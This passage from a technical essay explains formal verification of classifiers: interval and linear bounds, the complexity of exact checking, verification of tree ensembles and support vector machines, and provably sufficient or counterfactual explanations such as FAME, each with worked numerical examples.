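The box analysis loses precision only at the last step, which computes 1.5 − u − v, where u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(−x). At least one of u and v is always 0, so the pairs (u, v) that can occur form an L along two edges of a square. The tightest box around the L is the whole square, and the analysis returns exactly that box before the last step. On the L, 1.5 − u − v is never below 0.5, but at the far corner of the square it is −0.5. If every step satisfied the equation, the whole computation would too, because each step would pass on the tightest description of the values that can occur.

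Replacing the rule for the last step would not help. Giacobazzi and colleagues call α ∘ f ∘ γ the best correct approximation of f. It applies f exactly to all points that a description covers, then gives the tightest description of the results. The interval rule for subtraction is already the best correct approximation. Treating m as a single operation would give the exact range [0.5, 1.5] on this region, but computing that range is the problem the checker was meant to solve.

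A rule satisfying the equation exists if and only if α(f(X)) = α(f(γ(α(X)))) for every set X. This condition depends only on the function and the abstract domain. Intervals fail it for the margin m, even when m is treated as a single operation. If X contains only −1 and 1, the margin is 0.5 at both points, but the interval around X is [−1, 1], where the margin goes up to 1.5.

Giacobazzi and colleagues give a similar example with a loop. A program starts with x = 9 and subtracts 2 while x is above 0, so it ends with x = −1. The values that reach the test are 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1. The interval that covers them, [−1, 9], also contains 0, which would end the loop, so the analysis gives [−1, 0]. If the program subtracts 1 instead, the values have no gaps and the analysis gives exactly 0.

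A complete abstraction can be useless. A domain whose only description is "any number" satisfies the equation for every function, because both sides are always "any number". Giacobazzi, Mastroeni and Perantoni, in *How fitting is your abstract domain?*, cite a proof that only this kind of domain and the kind that stores every set exactly are complete for all programs in a general-purpose language. They propose a separate requirement, adequacy, under which the result must be strictly more precise than a chosen bound. For instance, a domain that records only signs is adequate for doubling 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, where the result is "at least 0", but not for doubling −1, 0 and 1, where the result is "any number".

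A checker also doesn't need a complete abstraction to return pass. At b = 2.5, intervals give [0.5, 2.5] instead of [1.5, 2.5], and the property still passes. If the equation holds on the region and the domain can express "the margin is above 0", the checker passes the property exactly when it is true.

Zonotopes and general polyhedra need a modified definition of completeness, because a set may have no tightest description in these domains, and then α does not exist. Mastroeni and Pasqua, in *Domain Precision in Galois Connection-less Abstract Interpretation*, replace α with any fixed rule that picks a description covering each set, so completeness depends on the rule chosen.

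### One function, several formulas

An interval checker evaluates a function's formula, so it can give different verdicts on two formulas for the same function. Since ReLU(−x) = ReLU(x) − x, the margin b − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals b + x − 2ReLU(x). At b = 2.5 on [−1, 1], the first formula passes. For the second, the checker adds 2.5, [−1, 1] and [−2, 0] to get [−0.5, 3.5], so it returns unknown.

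Rewriting can also tighten the bounds. On [−1, 1] the sum of the two ReLU terms never exceeds 1, and one more ReLU can build this fact into the formula:

| Formula, with b = 2.5 | Intervals on [−1, 1] | Intervals on [−0.5, 0.5] |
|---|---|---|
| b − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | [0.5, 2.5] | [1.5, 2.5] |
| b + x − 2ReLU(x) | [−0.5, 3.5] | [1, 3] |
| b − 1 + ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) | [1.5, 2.5] | [1.5, 2.5] |
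| Exact range | [1.5, 2.5] | [2, 2.5] |

The third formula agrees with the others only on [−1, 1]. Its extra ReLU excludes the impossible case in which both terms are 1, so the interval result on the full region is exact. On the smaller region, its interval result is no more precise than the first formula's.

Ranzato and Zanella trace such losses to repeated variables. For x in [−c, c], interval arithmetic gives [−2c, 2c] for x − x, although the answer is always 0, and [−c², c²] for x · x, although a square is never negative. The same loss affects even linear support vector machines, because training produces a sum with one term per support vector (a training example that the model keeps), and every input value occurs in every term. Multiplying out the sum gives a weighted sum in which each input value occurs once. With one input and two support vectors, for example, the decision value might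 be 3x − 2x + 2. On [−1, 1], intervals bound this by [−3, 7], but they bound the equal expression x + 2 by [1, 3], which contains only positive values.

The precision of an analysis depends on how the program is written. In *Analyzing Program Analyses*, Giacobazzi and colleagues prove that for every nontrivial abstraction there are two programs that compute the same function, but the analysis is complete for only one of them. They also prove that no algorithm can list all the programs for which the analysis is complete. For one ReLU network and one region, we could check completeness by computing the exact range with sign splitting and comparing it with the interval result, but once we have the exact range, we no longer need the intervals.

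### The cost of an exact answer

For a ReLU network, deciding whether a witness exists is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Katz and colleagues claimed the result in their 2017 paper on Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

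To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the witness as the evidence. But a witness is a list of real numbers, and they did not show that some witness can always be written down briefly. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are active (have a positive input). Given this list, linear programming can check in polynomial time whether a matching witness exists. So for networks with at most a fixed number of ReLUs, the whole query takes polynomial time, however many inputs there are.

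The other half of the proof encodes a logical formula as a network, as the sat_relu benchmark does, and works only if each input has to be 0 or 1. The component that Katz and colleagues designed to enforce this accepted every input between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

z = ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2

and required z = 0, which holds only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues later repaired this half themselves in an extended version.

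Restricting the shape of the network does not make the problem easy. Sälzer and Lange show that it stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Their *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) also proves hardness when the weights and constants are limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) covers networks of the opposite shape, with only four units per layer but any number of layers, where the sets of allowed inputs and outputs are convex. In each of these families, the number of ReLUs can grow without limit.

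The difficulty also depends on the kind of network and the kind of claim, as the results collected in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) show. For quantized networks, which compute with low-precision numbers, the problem is PSPACE-hard when the property is stated in terms of bits. This means it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. For certain graph neural networks, no algorithm can settle every query. If the answer may be off by a tolerance ε, the problem is NP-complete for every activation function with a bounded slope.

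Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, note that Katz and colleagues analysed the search for violations, not the proof that there are none. A fail always has short evidence, namely the list of ReLU signs. Most researchers believe that the same is not true of a pass. If they are right, some true robustness claims have no proof of polynomial length in any proof system, and some of the proofs that the competition plans to require in the long term for "unsat" answers would be very long.

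### Networks that intervals can analyse

Exact checking can take a lot of computation, but every continuous function has a close network approximation for which the much faster interval analysis gives nearly exact bounds. Baader and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019), and Wang and colleagues extended it to most other activation functions. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set, and let δ > 0. Then there is a network N such that, for every box B in that set, interval analysis of N on B gives an interval whose endpoints are within δ of those of the smallest interval containing f(B).

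It must be possible to combine copies of the activation function into a function that never decreases and levels off at two different heights. ReLU meets this condition because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) is 0 for x below −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. Multiplying the input by a large number makes the rise almost vertical. Differences of such steps give functions close to 1 on a small cell and close to 0 elsewhere, and the construction adds up many of these to approximate f.

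One consequence is that if any robust classifier exists for a task, some network classifies the same way and interval analysis can prove it robust. That network may differ from the one a developer has trained. A pass for it applies to the trained network only if the two networks' scores stay close enough throughout the region, and proving that is another verification problem. Building the new network is also impractical, because its size grows exponentially with the size of the domain. Dividing each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image into ten steps would give 10^784 cells. The theorem also gives no reason to expect ordinary training to find such a network.

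Wang and colleagues show that a cleverer construction could not avoid the difficulty. They consider the problem of computing both ends of a network's output range to within δ, where the inputs and output lie between 0 and 1. If δ is at least 1/2, answering 1/2 for both ends is always accurate enough. For any smaller δ, the problem is harder than NP-complete problems, under the standard assumption that coNP is not contained in NP. This is because a network can encode a logical formula, with outputs near 1 when the formula is true and near 0 when it is false. Computing both ends of the range therefore determines whether the formula can be true and whether it can be false.

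If a fast program could convert any network into one on which interval analysis is tight, running that analysis once on the result would solve this range problem. Under the same assumption, therefore, no such program exists, even for networks that are already robust. The clipped formula in the table above is a small example of the difficulty, because its designer had to know that the two terms never add up to more than 1 before adding the extra ReLU.

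The allowed error δ is also essential. No ReLU network that computes b − |x| exactly, which is the margin m(x) again, gives exact interval bounds on every region. The proof compares the region [−t, t] with its halves [−t, 0] and [0, t]:

1. Choose t so small that every unit whose value at x = 0 is not 0 keeps its sign in the interval analysis. ReLU then leaves such a unit unchanged or sets it to 0.
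2. For each unit, measure how far its interval extends above and below its value at x = 0. For the input x itself, the extension on [−t, t] is the sum of the extensions on the two halves.
3. Interval rules for affine steps preserve this addition. So does ReLU at a unit whose value at x = 0 is 0, because it keeps the upward extensions and removes the downward ones.
4. On each half, the true output falls from b to b − t, so a sound interval must extend at least t below b.
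5. On [−t, t] the interval therefore extends at least 2t below b, although the true minimum is b − t.

Rewriting the network can't remove this loss. The loss doesn't contradict the approximation theorem, because it affects only the smallest regions, where an error of t may be less than δ.

Linear bounds avoid this loss because they give the exact minimum of b − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) on every interval. They are still limited by treating ReLUs one at a time, as described in the previous section. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes getting past this limit by computing joint bounds only for a small subset of units, selected by a heuristic, which takes less computation than full joint bounds.

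### Measuring an incomplete analysis

The completeness equation has to hold for every set, but a classifier check concerns only one region. Local completeness requires the equation only for chosen sets. Partial completeness also allows an error, a distance of at most ε between α(f(X)) and f#(α(X)). In *A Logic for the Imprecision of Abstract Interpretations*, Campion, Dalla Preda and colleagues (2026) illustrate both with a program that computes the absolute value of a whole number. On the set {1, 5}, the interval analysis gives [1, 5], which is exact. On {−4, 4}, the only true result is 4, but the analysis gives [0, 4]. If the distance is the number of extra whole numbers, the error is 4.

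The smallest set whose description is the interval [−4, 4] is {−4, 4}, which contains only the interval's two ends. Campion and colleagues call such a set a generator. In this example, an error bound proved for the generator also holds for every larger set with the same interval, so the analysis does not have to check those sets separately.

For margins, the useful distance is how far the computed lower bound L lies below the true minimum. If a designer can prove that this distance is at most ε, L can be used to refute the claim as well as prove it. The verdict is still pass when L > 0. When L ≤ −ε, the true minimum is at most L + ε ≤ 0, so the verdict is fail, even without a witness. The claim remains undecided when −ε < L ≤ 0. In the family b − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], the interval bound is 1 below the true minimum for every b. At b = 0.8 the bound is −1.2, so with ε = 1 the verdict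 is fail.

Proving such a limit for a whole network means following the error through its steps. The logic of Campion and colleagues does this for programs, and a network without loops is a simple program. Suppose the first part of a program has an error of at most e1 and the second part adds at most e2 of its own. Let ω(t) be the most that the second part's abstract result can change when its abstract input changes by t. The total error is then at most

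e2 + ω(e1)

When a step adds two intervals, an error of t in the endpoints of each becomes an error of up to 2t in the endpoints of the sum, so ω(t) = 2t. After many such layers, the resulting error limit can be valid but too large to settle any query.

Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity*, start from the function instead of the analysis. An ordinary Lipschitz condition limits how much an output can change for a given change of input. The abstract version requires the distance between the properties of two outputs to be at most k times the distance between the properties of the two inputs. In one of their examples, a malware detector counts occurrences of a suspicious pattern in a file and reports the count only as a range, such as 0–9 or 10–19. The input property is the file's bytes, ignoring their order, so reordering the bytes should leave the range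 unchanged. Changing a few bytes should move the range only a limited distance.

A function with this property has a complete best correct approximation if the distance meets some mild conditions. A set and its description have the same abstract property, so the distance between them is 0, and the distance between their results must also be 0. Whether a function has the property doesn't depend on how it is written. But a layer-by-layer analysis can lose precision, because two functions that each have the property may not have it when run one after the other.

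With k = 0, the condition implies robustness at every radius. If the output property is the predicted class, every input must then get the same class, so the condition is too strong for a useful classifier.

### Trees, support vector machines and nearest neighbours

Some classifiers are easier to check completely than neural networks. A two-class linear support vector machine, for example, needs no splitting. Ranzato and Zanella prove that interval checking is complete for it when the model is in the multiplied-out form, the arithmetic is exact, and the region is a box. Each input value then occurs once, and its weight determines which end of its interval gives the lowest decision value.

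With more than two classes, combining the scores can lose this completeness. In one of Ranzato and Zanella's examples, the region contains two inputs. The scores of classes 1, 2 and 3 are 3, −1 and 2 on one input and 1, −1 and 0.5 on the other, so class 1 has the highest score on both. A checker that keeps a separate set of scores for each class has {1, 3} for class 1 and {0.5, 2} for class 3, so it can't rule out that class 3 scores 2 while class 1 scores 1.

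The same happens when a model has one classifier for each pair of classes and counts their votes. In Ranzato and Zanella's example with five classes, class 1 gets three votes on both inputs and always wins. But only two of its votes come from the same pairs each time, and class 5 could get up to four votes if every varying result went in its favor. Ranzato and Zanella regard these losses as inherent in the two schemes. For linear scores, however, a checker can subtract one class's formula from another's before inserting the intervals. Each difference is also linear, so every comparison is exact, and class 1 wins everywhere if all its comparisons pass.

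Abstract interpretation of support vector machines with nonlinear kernels loses precision on the squares, exponentials and repeated inputs in the classifier's formula. Ranzato and Zanella nevertheless proved a significantly higher share of test images robust for their support vector machines than DeepPoly did for neural networks. Both the models and the checkers differed, so the comparison doesn't show which analysis is more precise.

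A decision tree sends an input through a series of threshold tests, such as "is x3 at most 0.4?", until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box. We can check a single tree completely by finding the leaves whose boxes overlap the region and reading their answers. The work grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

A tree ensemble adds the outputs of many trees, and bounding each tree separately ignores that they share an input. Suppose one tree adds 2 to the margin when x is at most 0.5 and subtracts 1 otherwise, while a second tree does the reverse. The margin is always 1, but separate bounds give [−2, 4]. Splitting the region at 0.5 gives the exact margin on both sides and proves that it is positive. Splitting at every threshold always settles a query about an ensemble, because the margin is constant on each piece and one run of the model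 gives its value. There are finitely many thresholds, so this procedure always ends, whereas repeated halving may not.

Checking an ensemble piece by piece can still take very long, since k thresholds on each of n inputs give up to (k + 1)^n pieces. Ensembles can also encode logical formulas, without the extra component that the ReLU network needed to rule out fractional inputs, because their thresholds already turn every input into true or false. For each clause, such as "x1 or not x2 or x5", a small tree tests whether each input in the clause is above 0.5 and adds 1 to the rival's score if the clause is true. With c clauses and a fixed score of c − 0.5 for the intended class, a witness exists exactly when all the clauses can be true together. So finding a witness is NP-hard for ensembles too.

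A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new input the class of the closest stored training example, or the most common class among the k closest. If the stored points are 3 for class A and 5 for class B, and x ranges over [−2, 2], the distances are 3 − x, in [1, 5], and 5 − x, in [3, 7]. These intervals overlap, so comparing them gives unknown, although the point at 3 is always closer. Subtracting the formulas before computing intervals gives a difference of exactly 2, which proves that the class is always A. The same method works for straight-line distance in higher dimensions if the distances are squared first, because the difference between two squared distances is linear in the input.

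Comparing stored points in pairs is still not always enough. Let the input be (x, 0) with x in [0, 4]. Class A has stored points at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and class B has one at (2, 3). The nearest class A point is at most 2 away and the class B point is at least 3 away, so the answer is always A. But neither class A point is closer than the class B point throughout the region. At x = 4, for example, (0, 0) is 4 away and the class B point is only about 3.6 away. Pairwise comparison can prove the claim if the region is split at x = 2, because a single class A point is then the closest throughout each half.

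## Verdicts on a classifier's explanations

A pass shows that a classifier gives the same answer throughout a region, but not which parts of the input the answer depends on. People use explanations to learn this, and some explanations are precise enough for a checker to return pass, fail or unknown. A sufficient explanation lists input features whose actual values guarantee the answer. A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input that would receive a different answer. A saliency map scores each pixel by its influence on the answer.

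### Sufficient, minimal and minimum sets

Let x be the original input and S a set of its features, such as some of the pixels of an image. S is a sufficient explanation (also called an abductive explanation) on the region X if

m(x′) > 0 for every x′ in X that agrees with x on all the features in S

Checking whether a set of features S is sufficient is an ordinary robustness query on a smaller region, in which the features in S have zero-width intervals and the free features keep their full intervals. A pass proves that S is sufficient, and a fail comes with a witness that changes only free features.

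Adding features to S shrinks the region, so a sufficient set stays sufficient when it grows. The set of all features is always sufficient if the model assigns x to the intended class, but it tells the user nothing. Smaller sets are more informative, and "small" has two meanings here:

- A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient.
- A sufficient set is minimum if no sufficient set has fewer features.

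Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with three features. Fixing x2 and x3 together guarantees the class, but fixing either one alone does not, so {x2, x3} is a minimal explanation. Fixing x1 alone also guarantees the class, so {x1} is the minimum explanation. If the classifier is robust on the whole region, the only minimal explanation is the empty set, because no feature needs to be fixed to guarantee the class.

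### The deletion algorithm

The standard way to find a minimal explanation is to start with all the features and try to free them one at a time, as Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, describe. At each step, the checker tests whether the prediction holds when one more feature is free in addition to those already freed:

- If the verdict is pass, the feature leaves the explanation and stays free in all later queries.
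- If the verdict is fail, the feature stays in the explanation, because freeing it allows a violation.
- If the verdict is unknown, the feature also stays, for safety.

One run through the features is enough when every verdict is definite. A witness that rules out freeing a feature remains in the region when later steps free more features, so the algorithm never needs to test that feature again. An MNIST image therefore takes 784 queries.

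An unknown verdict can't make the result insufficient, but it can make it too large. Take the margin

m = 1.5 − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) − 0.25·x2

at the input (0, 0), with x1 in [−1, 1] and x2 in [0, 1]. The two ReLU terms add up to at most 1, so the smallest margin on the whole region is 1.5 − 1 − 0.25 = 0.25. The prediction never changes, and the right explanation is the empty set. With interval bounds, the algorithm gives a different result:

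| Query | Interval bound L | Verdict | Explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free x1, hold x2 at 0 | 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 | unknown | {x1, x2} |
| Free x2, hold x1 at 0 | 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25 | pass | {x1} |

The set {x1} is sufficient, but a user would wrongly conclude that the classifier needs x1 to stay near 0. Testing x2 first gives the same set. Linear bounds avoid the mistake because x1 cancels, as before. They give L = 0.5 when x1 is free and L = 0.25 when both features are free.

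If a tool lists only the final set, readers cannot tell which features it kept because it found a witness and which it kept because it could not decide. Suppose the final set has k features, of which u are undecided. The other k − u have witnesses, so they belong to every sufficient set inside the final one, and any minimal explanation inside it has between k − u and k features. In the example, k and u are both 1, so a minimal explanation has either 0 or 1 features.

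### Why separate passes cannot be pooled

Running hundreds of queries in sequence is slow, and it is tempting to test all the features separately, in parallel, and free every one that passes. This is unsound. Let

m = 1.5 − x1 − x2

at (0, 0), with both features in [0, 1]. Freeing x1 alone gives a smallest margin of 0.5, and so does freeing x2 alone. If both are free, the margin at (1, 1) is −0.5. The two passes are correct, but they cover only two edges of the square, and the violations lie in the opposite corner. Kleene's "and" doesn't apply, because it combines two claims about one region, while these passes concern different regions.

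Fail verdicts on separate features can be combined. If the margin were 1.5 − 2x1 − 2x2, changing either feature alone could lower it to −0.5, so each feature has its own witness. Each witness leaves the other feature at its original value, so it stays valid whether that feature is fixed or freed, and both features belong in the explanation. Boumazouza and colleagues give this asymmetry between fails and passes as the reason a tool can add needed features in parallel but cannot free unneeded ones in the same way.

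A single query that frees several features together is sound. VeriX+, reportedly the strongest earlier method, uses such queries in a binary search. It tries to free half of the remaining features at once and, if this fails, splits that half and tries the parts. This gives the same result as testing features one at a time, and takes far fewer queries when large groups are irrelevant. But VeriX+ must first order the features. The order affects both the runtime and the size of the explanation, and choosing a good one requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. VeriX+ also relies on Marabou, an exact solver that runs only on CPUs and doesn't scale to large networks.

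### FAME's joint bound

FAME avoids a fixed order by using the linear bounds themselves instead of only the verdicts. For each rival class i, linear bounds give an upper limit on the rival's lead over the intended class, as a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant. FAME splits this limit into two parts:

- b_i is the value of the limit at the original input.
- c_ij is the most that feature j can add to it by moving within its interval.

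A set A of features can be freed together if, for every rival i,

b_i + (sum of c_ij over all j in A) ≤ 0

The sum covers the worst case in which all the freed features work against the intended class at once, so the test accounts for combinations that separate queries miss. For m = 1.5 − x1 − x2, the rival's lead is −1.5 + x1 + x2. This gives b = −1.5 and a cost of 1 for each feature. One feature fits within the budget of 1.5, and two do not. For the earlier margin with the two ReLU terms, the linear limit is −0.5 + 0.25·x2. The costs are 0 and 0.25, both features fit within the budget of 0.5, and FAME returns the empty set. (The test allows a sum of exactly 0, where the classes might tie, although the paper's definition of robustness requires a strictly positive margin.)

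Freeing as many features as possible is a knapsack problem, because each freed feature uses up part of a limited budget. There is one budget per rival class, so an MNIST image has nine. With a single rival, it is optimal to free the features that use the least budget first. With several, the problem is NP-hard, and FAME uses a greedy rule that frees the feature whose largest share of any budget is smallest. In an example from the paper, the budgets are 10 and 20, and three features use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3). Their largest shares are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, so the rule frees the third feature first. The first feature then also fits, for a total of (5, 11), but adding the second would use 12 from the first budget, which exceeds its limit of 10. In single-round tests, the greedy rule was roughly ten times as fast as an exact solver, and its explanations were at most about nine features larger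 on average.

The linear bounds must hold for every allowed change to the features, so they may be very loose if every pixel can vary. Another class may then appear to score higher than the predicted one even on the unchanged image, which leaves no budget for freeing features. FAME therefore computes bounds for a smaller region, in which at most m features differ from their original values, and uses them to free a batch of at most m features. It then computes new bounds for a region in which the freed features and at most m others can vary, and repeats this for different values of m until no batch can be freed. Finally, it tests the remaining features one by one with CROWN.

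The result is minimal only relative to these bounds. If the bounds are fixed and linear, two features that each exceed the budget alone can't fit within it together. Each feature can stay at its original value, so the amount of the budget it uses is never negative, and adding a second feature never leaves more of the budget for the first. The appendix includes an example meant to show that one-by-one testing can miss a pair that fits only together, but this could happen only if the bounds changed between tests.

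### How close FAME comes to a minimal explanation

To measure the remaining gap, FAME first attacks the classifier. For each feature still in the explanation, it searches for a violation that changes only that feature and the ones already freed. Finding one proves that the feature is needed, and FAME can confirm all such features in parallel. VeriX+ then tests the features that neither the bounds nor the attacks have settled.

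Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on four small networks, two for MNIST and two for the ten most common classes in GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs. The fully connected MNIST network has two hidden layers of ten units each. Input values could change by up to 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for traffic signs. The table covers images on which the network was not robust, and gives the average number of features in an explanation, with the average time in brackets.

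| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME | Unsettled after attacks | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.2 (13.9 s) | 225.1 (8.8 s) | 44.2 | 224.4 (13.7 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.8 (56.7 s) | 122.1 (5.6 s) | 104.1 | 113.5 (33.8 s) |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313.4 (56.2 s) | 332.7 (5.3 s) | 11.9 | 332.7 (9.3 s) |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338.3 (185.0 s) | 322.4 (7.4 s) | 219.6 | 322.4 (138.1 s) |

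FAME was faster on all four networks, by a factor of up to 25. Its explanations were about 19 features larger on the fully connected traffic-sign network, although the paper describes them as consistently smaller. On that network, a single round of freeing gave explanations averaging 243 features, compared with 333 for the full procedure. More rounds should only free more features, and the paper does not explain the difference.

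The paper calls the number of unsettled features the distance to minimality, but it is an upper limit on that distance, because an unsettled feature may turn out to be needed. For the convolutional MNIST network, the attacks confirmed only about 18 of the 122 features, so a minimal explanation inside FAME's set could have had anywhere from about 18 to 122 features. The exact step removed 8.6 features on average for this network and fewer than one for the other three. Nearly all the unsettled features were therefore needed, unless Marabou also ran out of time on some of them, which the averages don't show. If they were needed, the bounds were seldom the reason they stayed unsettled, and the attack was failing to find witnesses that existed. The attack takes only one step along the gradient, and a stronger attack might have narrowed the range with little extra computation.

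FAME also produced explanations for ResNet-2B, a larger network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs of 1,024 pixels, with changes of up to 2/255. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on this network. With a single round of bounds, FAME freed between five and six pixels on average. Repeated rounds freed an average of 476 and took about 32 minutes per image. The full pipeline, which adds the one-by-one tests, freed a reported average of only 241. Those tests can only free more pixels, so the two averages presumably cover different sets of images. An explanation with 241 free pixels contains the other 783, about three quarters of the photograph.

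### Explaining a smaller network first

Running the same queries on a smaller network also saves time. Bassan and colleagues build an abstract network by removing units from a layer and replacing their combined effect on the next layer with an interval that covers everything they could have contributed for the inputs in the query. This loses little precision when the units barely vary, for example when many sigmoid units return values close to 1.

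The abstract network outputs an interval for each score, and this interval always contains the original network's score. A set of features that is sufficient for the abstract network is therefore sufficient for the original one, apart from exact ties. If the predicted class's interval overlaps a rival's, the query is undecided.

The margin with two ReLU terms shows both cases. When x1 stays at 0, both ReLU units return 0, so removing them loses nothing, and the smaller network is enough to prove that x2 can be free. When x1 is free, each unit can return anything in [0, 1]. Removing both leaves a margin of [−0.5, 1.5] at x2 = 0, so the query is undecided.

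The algorithm tests features one by one, as in one-by-one deletion, but first tries each query on an abstract network with 10 percent of the original's units. If the check passes, the feature is free. Otherwise the algorithm runs the abstract network's counterexample on the original network. If the original network changes its prediction, the feature is needed. If not, the counterexample came from the abstraction, and the algorithm restores another 10 percent of the units and tries again, up to the full network.

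Bassan and colleagues prove that this produces the same minimal explanation as deletion on the original network. The proof assumes that a check on the full network always gives a definite answer. Their experiments used CORA, a verifier that encloses the outputs in larger sets. Two of their three main networks have sigmoid units, to which ReLU sign splitting doesn't apply. If a check on the full network were undecided, the explanation would still be sufficient but might not be minimal.

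| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change per value | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Time, original network only | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Time, with smaller networks | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Time limit for the size comparison | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Size, original network only | 408.7 | 448.7 | 502.4 |
| Size, with smaller networks | 204.4 | 308.2 | 230.6 |

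Smaller networks cut the running time by 36 to 56 percent. The explanations in the table are also smaller, but only because of the time limit. When time runs out, every feature the algorithm has not yet tested stays in the explanation. Without a limit, both methods should arrive at the same set.

The paper also reports tests of Anchors and SIS, two popular methods that rely on sampling instead of proofs. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but only 25 percent of its explanations were sufficient for MNIST, 17 percent for GTSRB and 3 percent for CIFAR-10. SIS did worse on all three.

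### What a sufficient explanation leaves open

More than one set of features can pass. In the example with margin 1.5 − x1 − x2, both {x1} and {x2} are minimal, and the algorithm's result depends on which feature it tries to free first. On MNIST, Bassan and colleagues found that explanations averaged 153 pixels when the algorithm started with the pixels to which the network is least sensitive, 176 when it ordered them by Shapley values (a common measure of importance), and 231 when it took them in their stored order. Because minimal sets can differ in size, FAME can return a set that is not minimal but is smaller than the minimal one from VeriX+.

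A feature left out of an explanation can still have an effect. If the explanation is {x2}, the free feature x1 still changes the margin exactly as much as x2 does. A feature belongs to every sufficient explanation only if changing it alone can change the prediction.

Sufficiency is a property of the classifier's function, not of the objects in its images. If a network had learned to recognise a sign by the bracket that holds it up, the bracket's pixels could form a sufficient explanation, and the pass would be correct. A wrong prediction can also have a sufficient explanation. Judging whether the features make sense requires other evidence. For GTSRB, which marks where the sign is in each photograph, Bassan and colleagues found that 93 percent of the pixels in their explanations lay on the sign, compared with 60 percent for Anchors. An explanation that passes this test may still be hard to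 read. FAME's explanations for the fully connected MNIST network average 225 of 784 pixels, and the check does not require them to form a recognisable shape.

The guarantee also covers only inputs inside the region. In one traffic-sign image, the smallest abstract network was enough to free the pixels of the red ring around the sign, and Bassan and colleagues comment that the ring does not seem very important. But a free pixel could change by only 0.01, or about two and a half steps on the scale from 0 to 255, so the check doesn't show that the network would recognise the sign with its ring painted over. A set of pixels that is sufficient for one region may be insufficient for a larger one. In their tests on MNIST, the average explanation grew from 59 pixels to 219 when the largest permitted change rose from 0.007 to 0.012.

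### Counterfactuals and retrained models

Suppose a bank's model rejects a mortgage application, and the bank gives the applicant a counterfactual explanation, which describes changes that would lead to approval. The bank can check this advice by running the model once on the changed application. But if the bank retrains the model while the applicant is making the changes, the new model may still reject the application. The risk is high because methods that look for the smallest sufficient change tend to find inputs just past the decision boundary.

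Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, check the advice against a whole set of possible future models. The input is now fixed, and every weight and constant in the model can change by up to δ. Computing with these intervals gives a range [l, u] for the model's output, where 0.5 or more means approval. The rule is:

- If l ≥ 0.5, the classification is "approved".
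- If u < 0.5, it is "rejected".
- Otherwise, it is "undefined".

In one of the paper's examples, the model applies a sigmoid to −x1 + x2, and the applicant's values are (0.7, 0.5). The sum is −0.2, so the model rejects the application. Raising x2 to 0.7 brings the sum to 0 and the output to exactly 0.5, which is enough for approval. With δ = 0.1, the sum can be anywhere between −0.14 and 0.14 and the output between about 0.47 and 0.53, so the result is undefined. (The paper prints 0.45 for the lower end of the output range.) Raising x2 to 0.86 gives an output range from 0.50 to 0.58, which passes.

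Jiang and colleagues leave the undefined case to future work. Their test has only two outcomes, "Δ-robust" (Δ is the set of permitted model changes) and "not Δ-robust", and it counts undefined results as not Δ-robust. In the example, they record the range that includes 0.5 as a rejection, contrary to their own rule. A valid counterfactual can't be "rejected", because the intervals cover the current model, which approves the application, so u is at least 0.5. Every valid counterfactual that does not pass is therefore undefined, and "not Δ-robust" covers both real fails and undecided cases.

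The example is a real fail, because with weights of −1.1 and 0.9, both within the permitted changes, the sum is −0.14 and the model rejects the application. The witness here is the model with these weights, instead of an input. For ReLU networks, Jiang and colleagues find the lowest output with mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables (here, one per ReLU) can only be 0 or 1. If there are two classes, the inputs are not negative and each weight can change by up to δ, some permitted network attains this lowest output, because the weights can vary independently. A value below the threshold then proves a fail, and the solver's result could give the weights of a model that rejects the application.

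Other cases may be undecided. If δ limits the combined size of all the changes, the intervals also include models whose combined change exceeds δ. With more than two classes, the test compares the lowest score of the desired class with the highest score of each rival. These two scores may come from different models, so the first can be below the second even if the desired class scores highest in every model.

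Treating an undecided case as "not robust" protects the applicant from advice that might stop working, but it can also require more change than necessary. In the example, x2 has to rise by 0.36 instead of 0.2 to pass. The extra change is justified here because the smaller one fails, but an applicant whose case was only undecided might make a similar effort unnecessarily. A pass covers only retraining that keeps the model's architecture and moves no weight by more than δ.

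### Gradients and saliency maps

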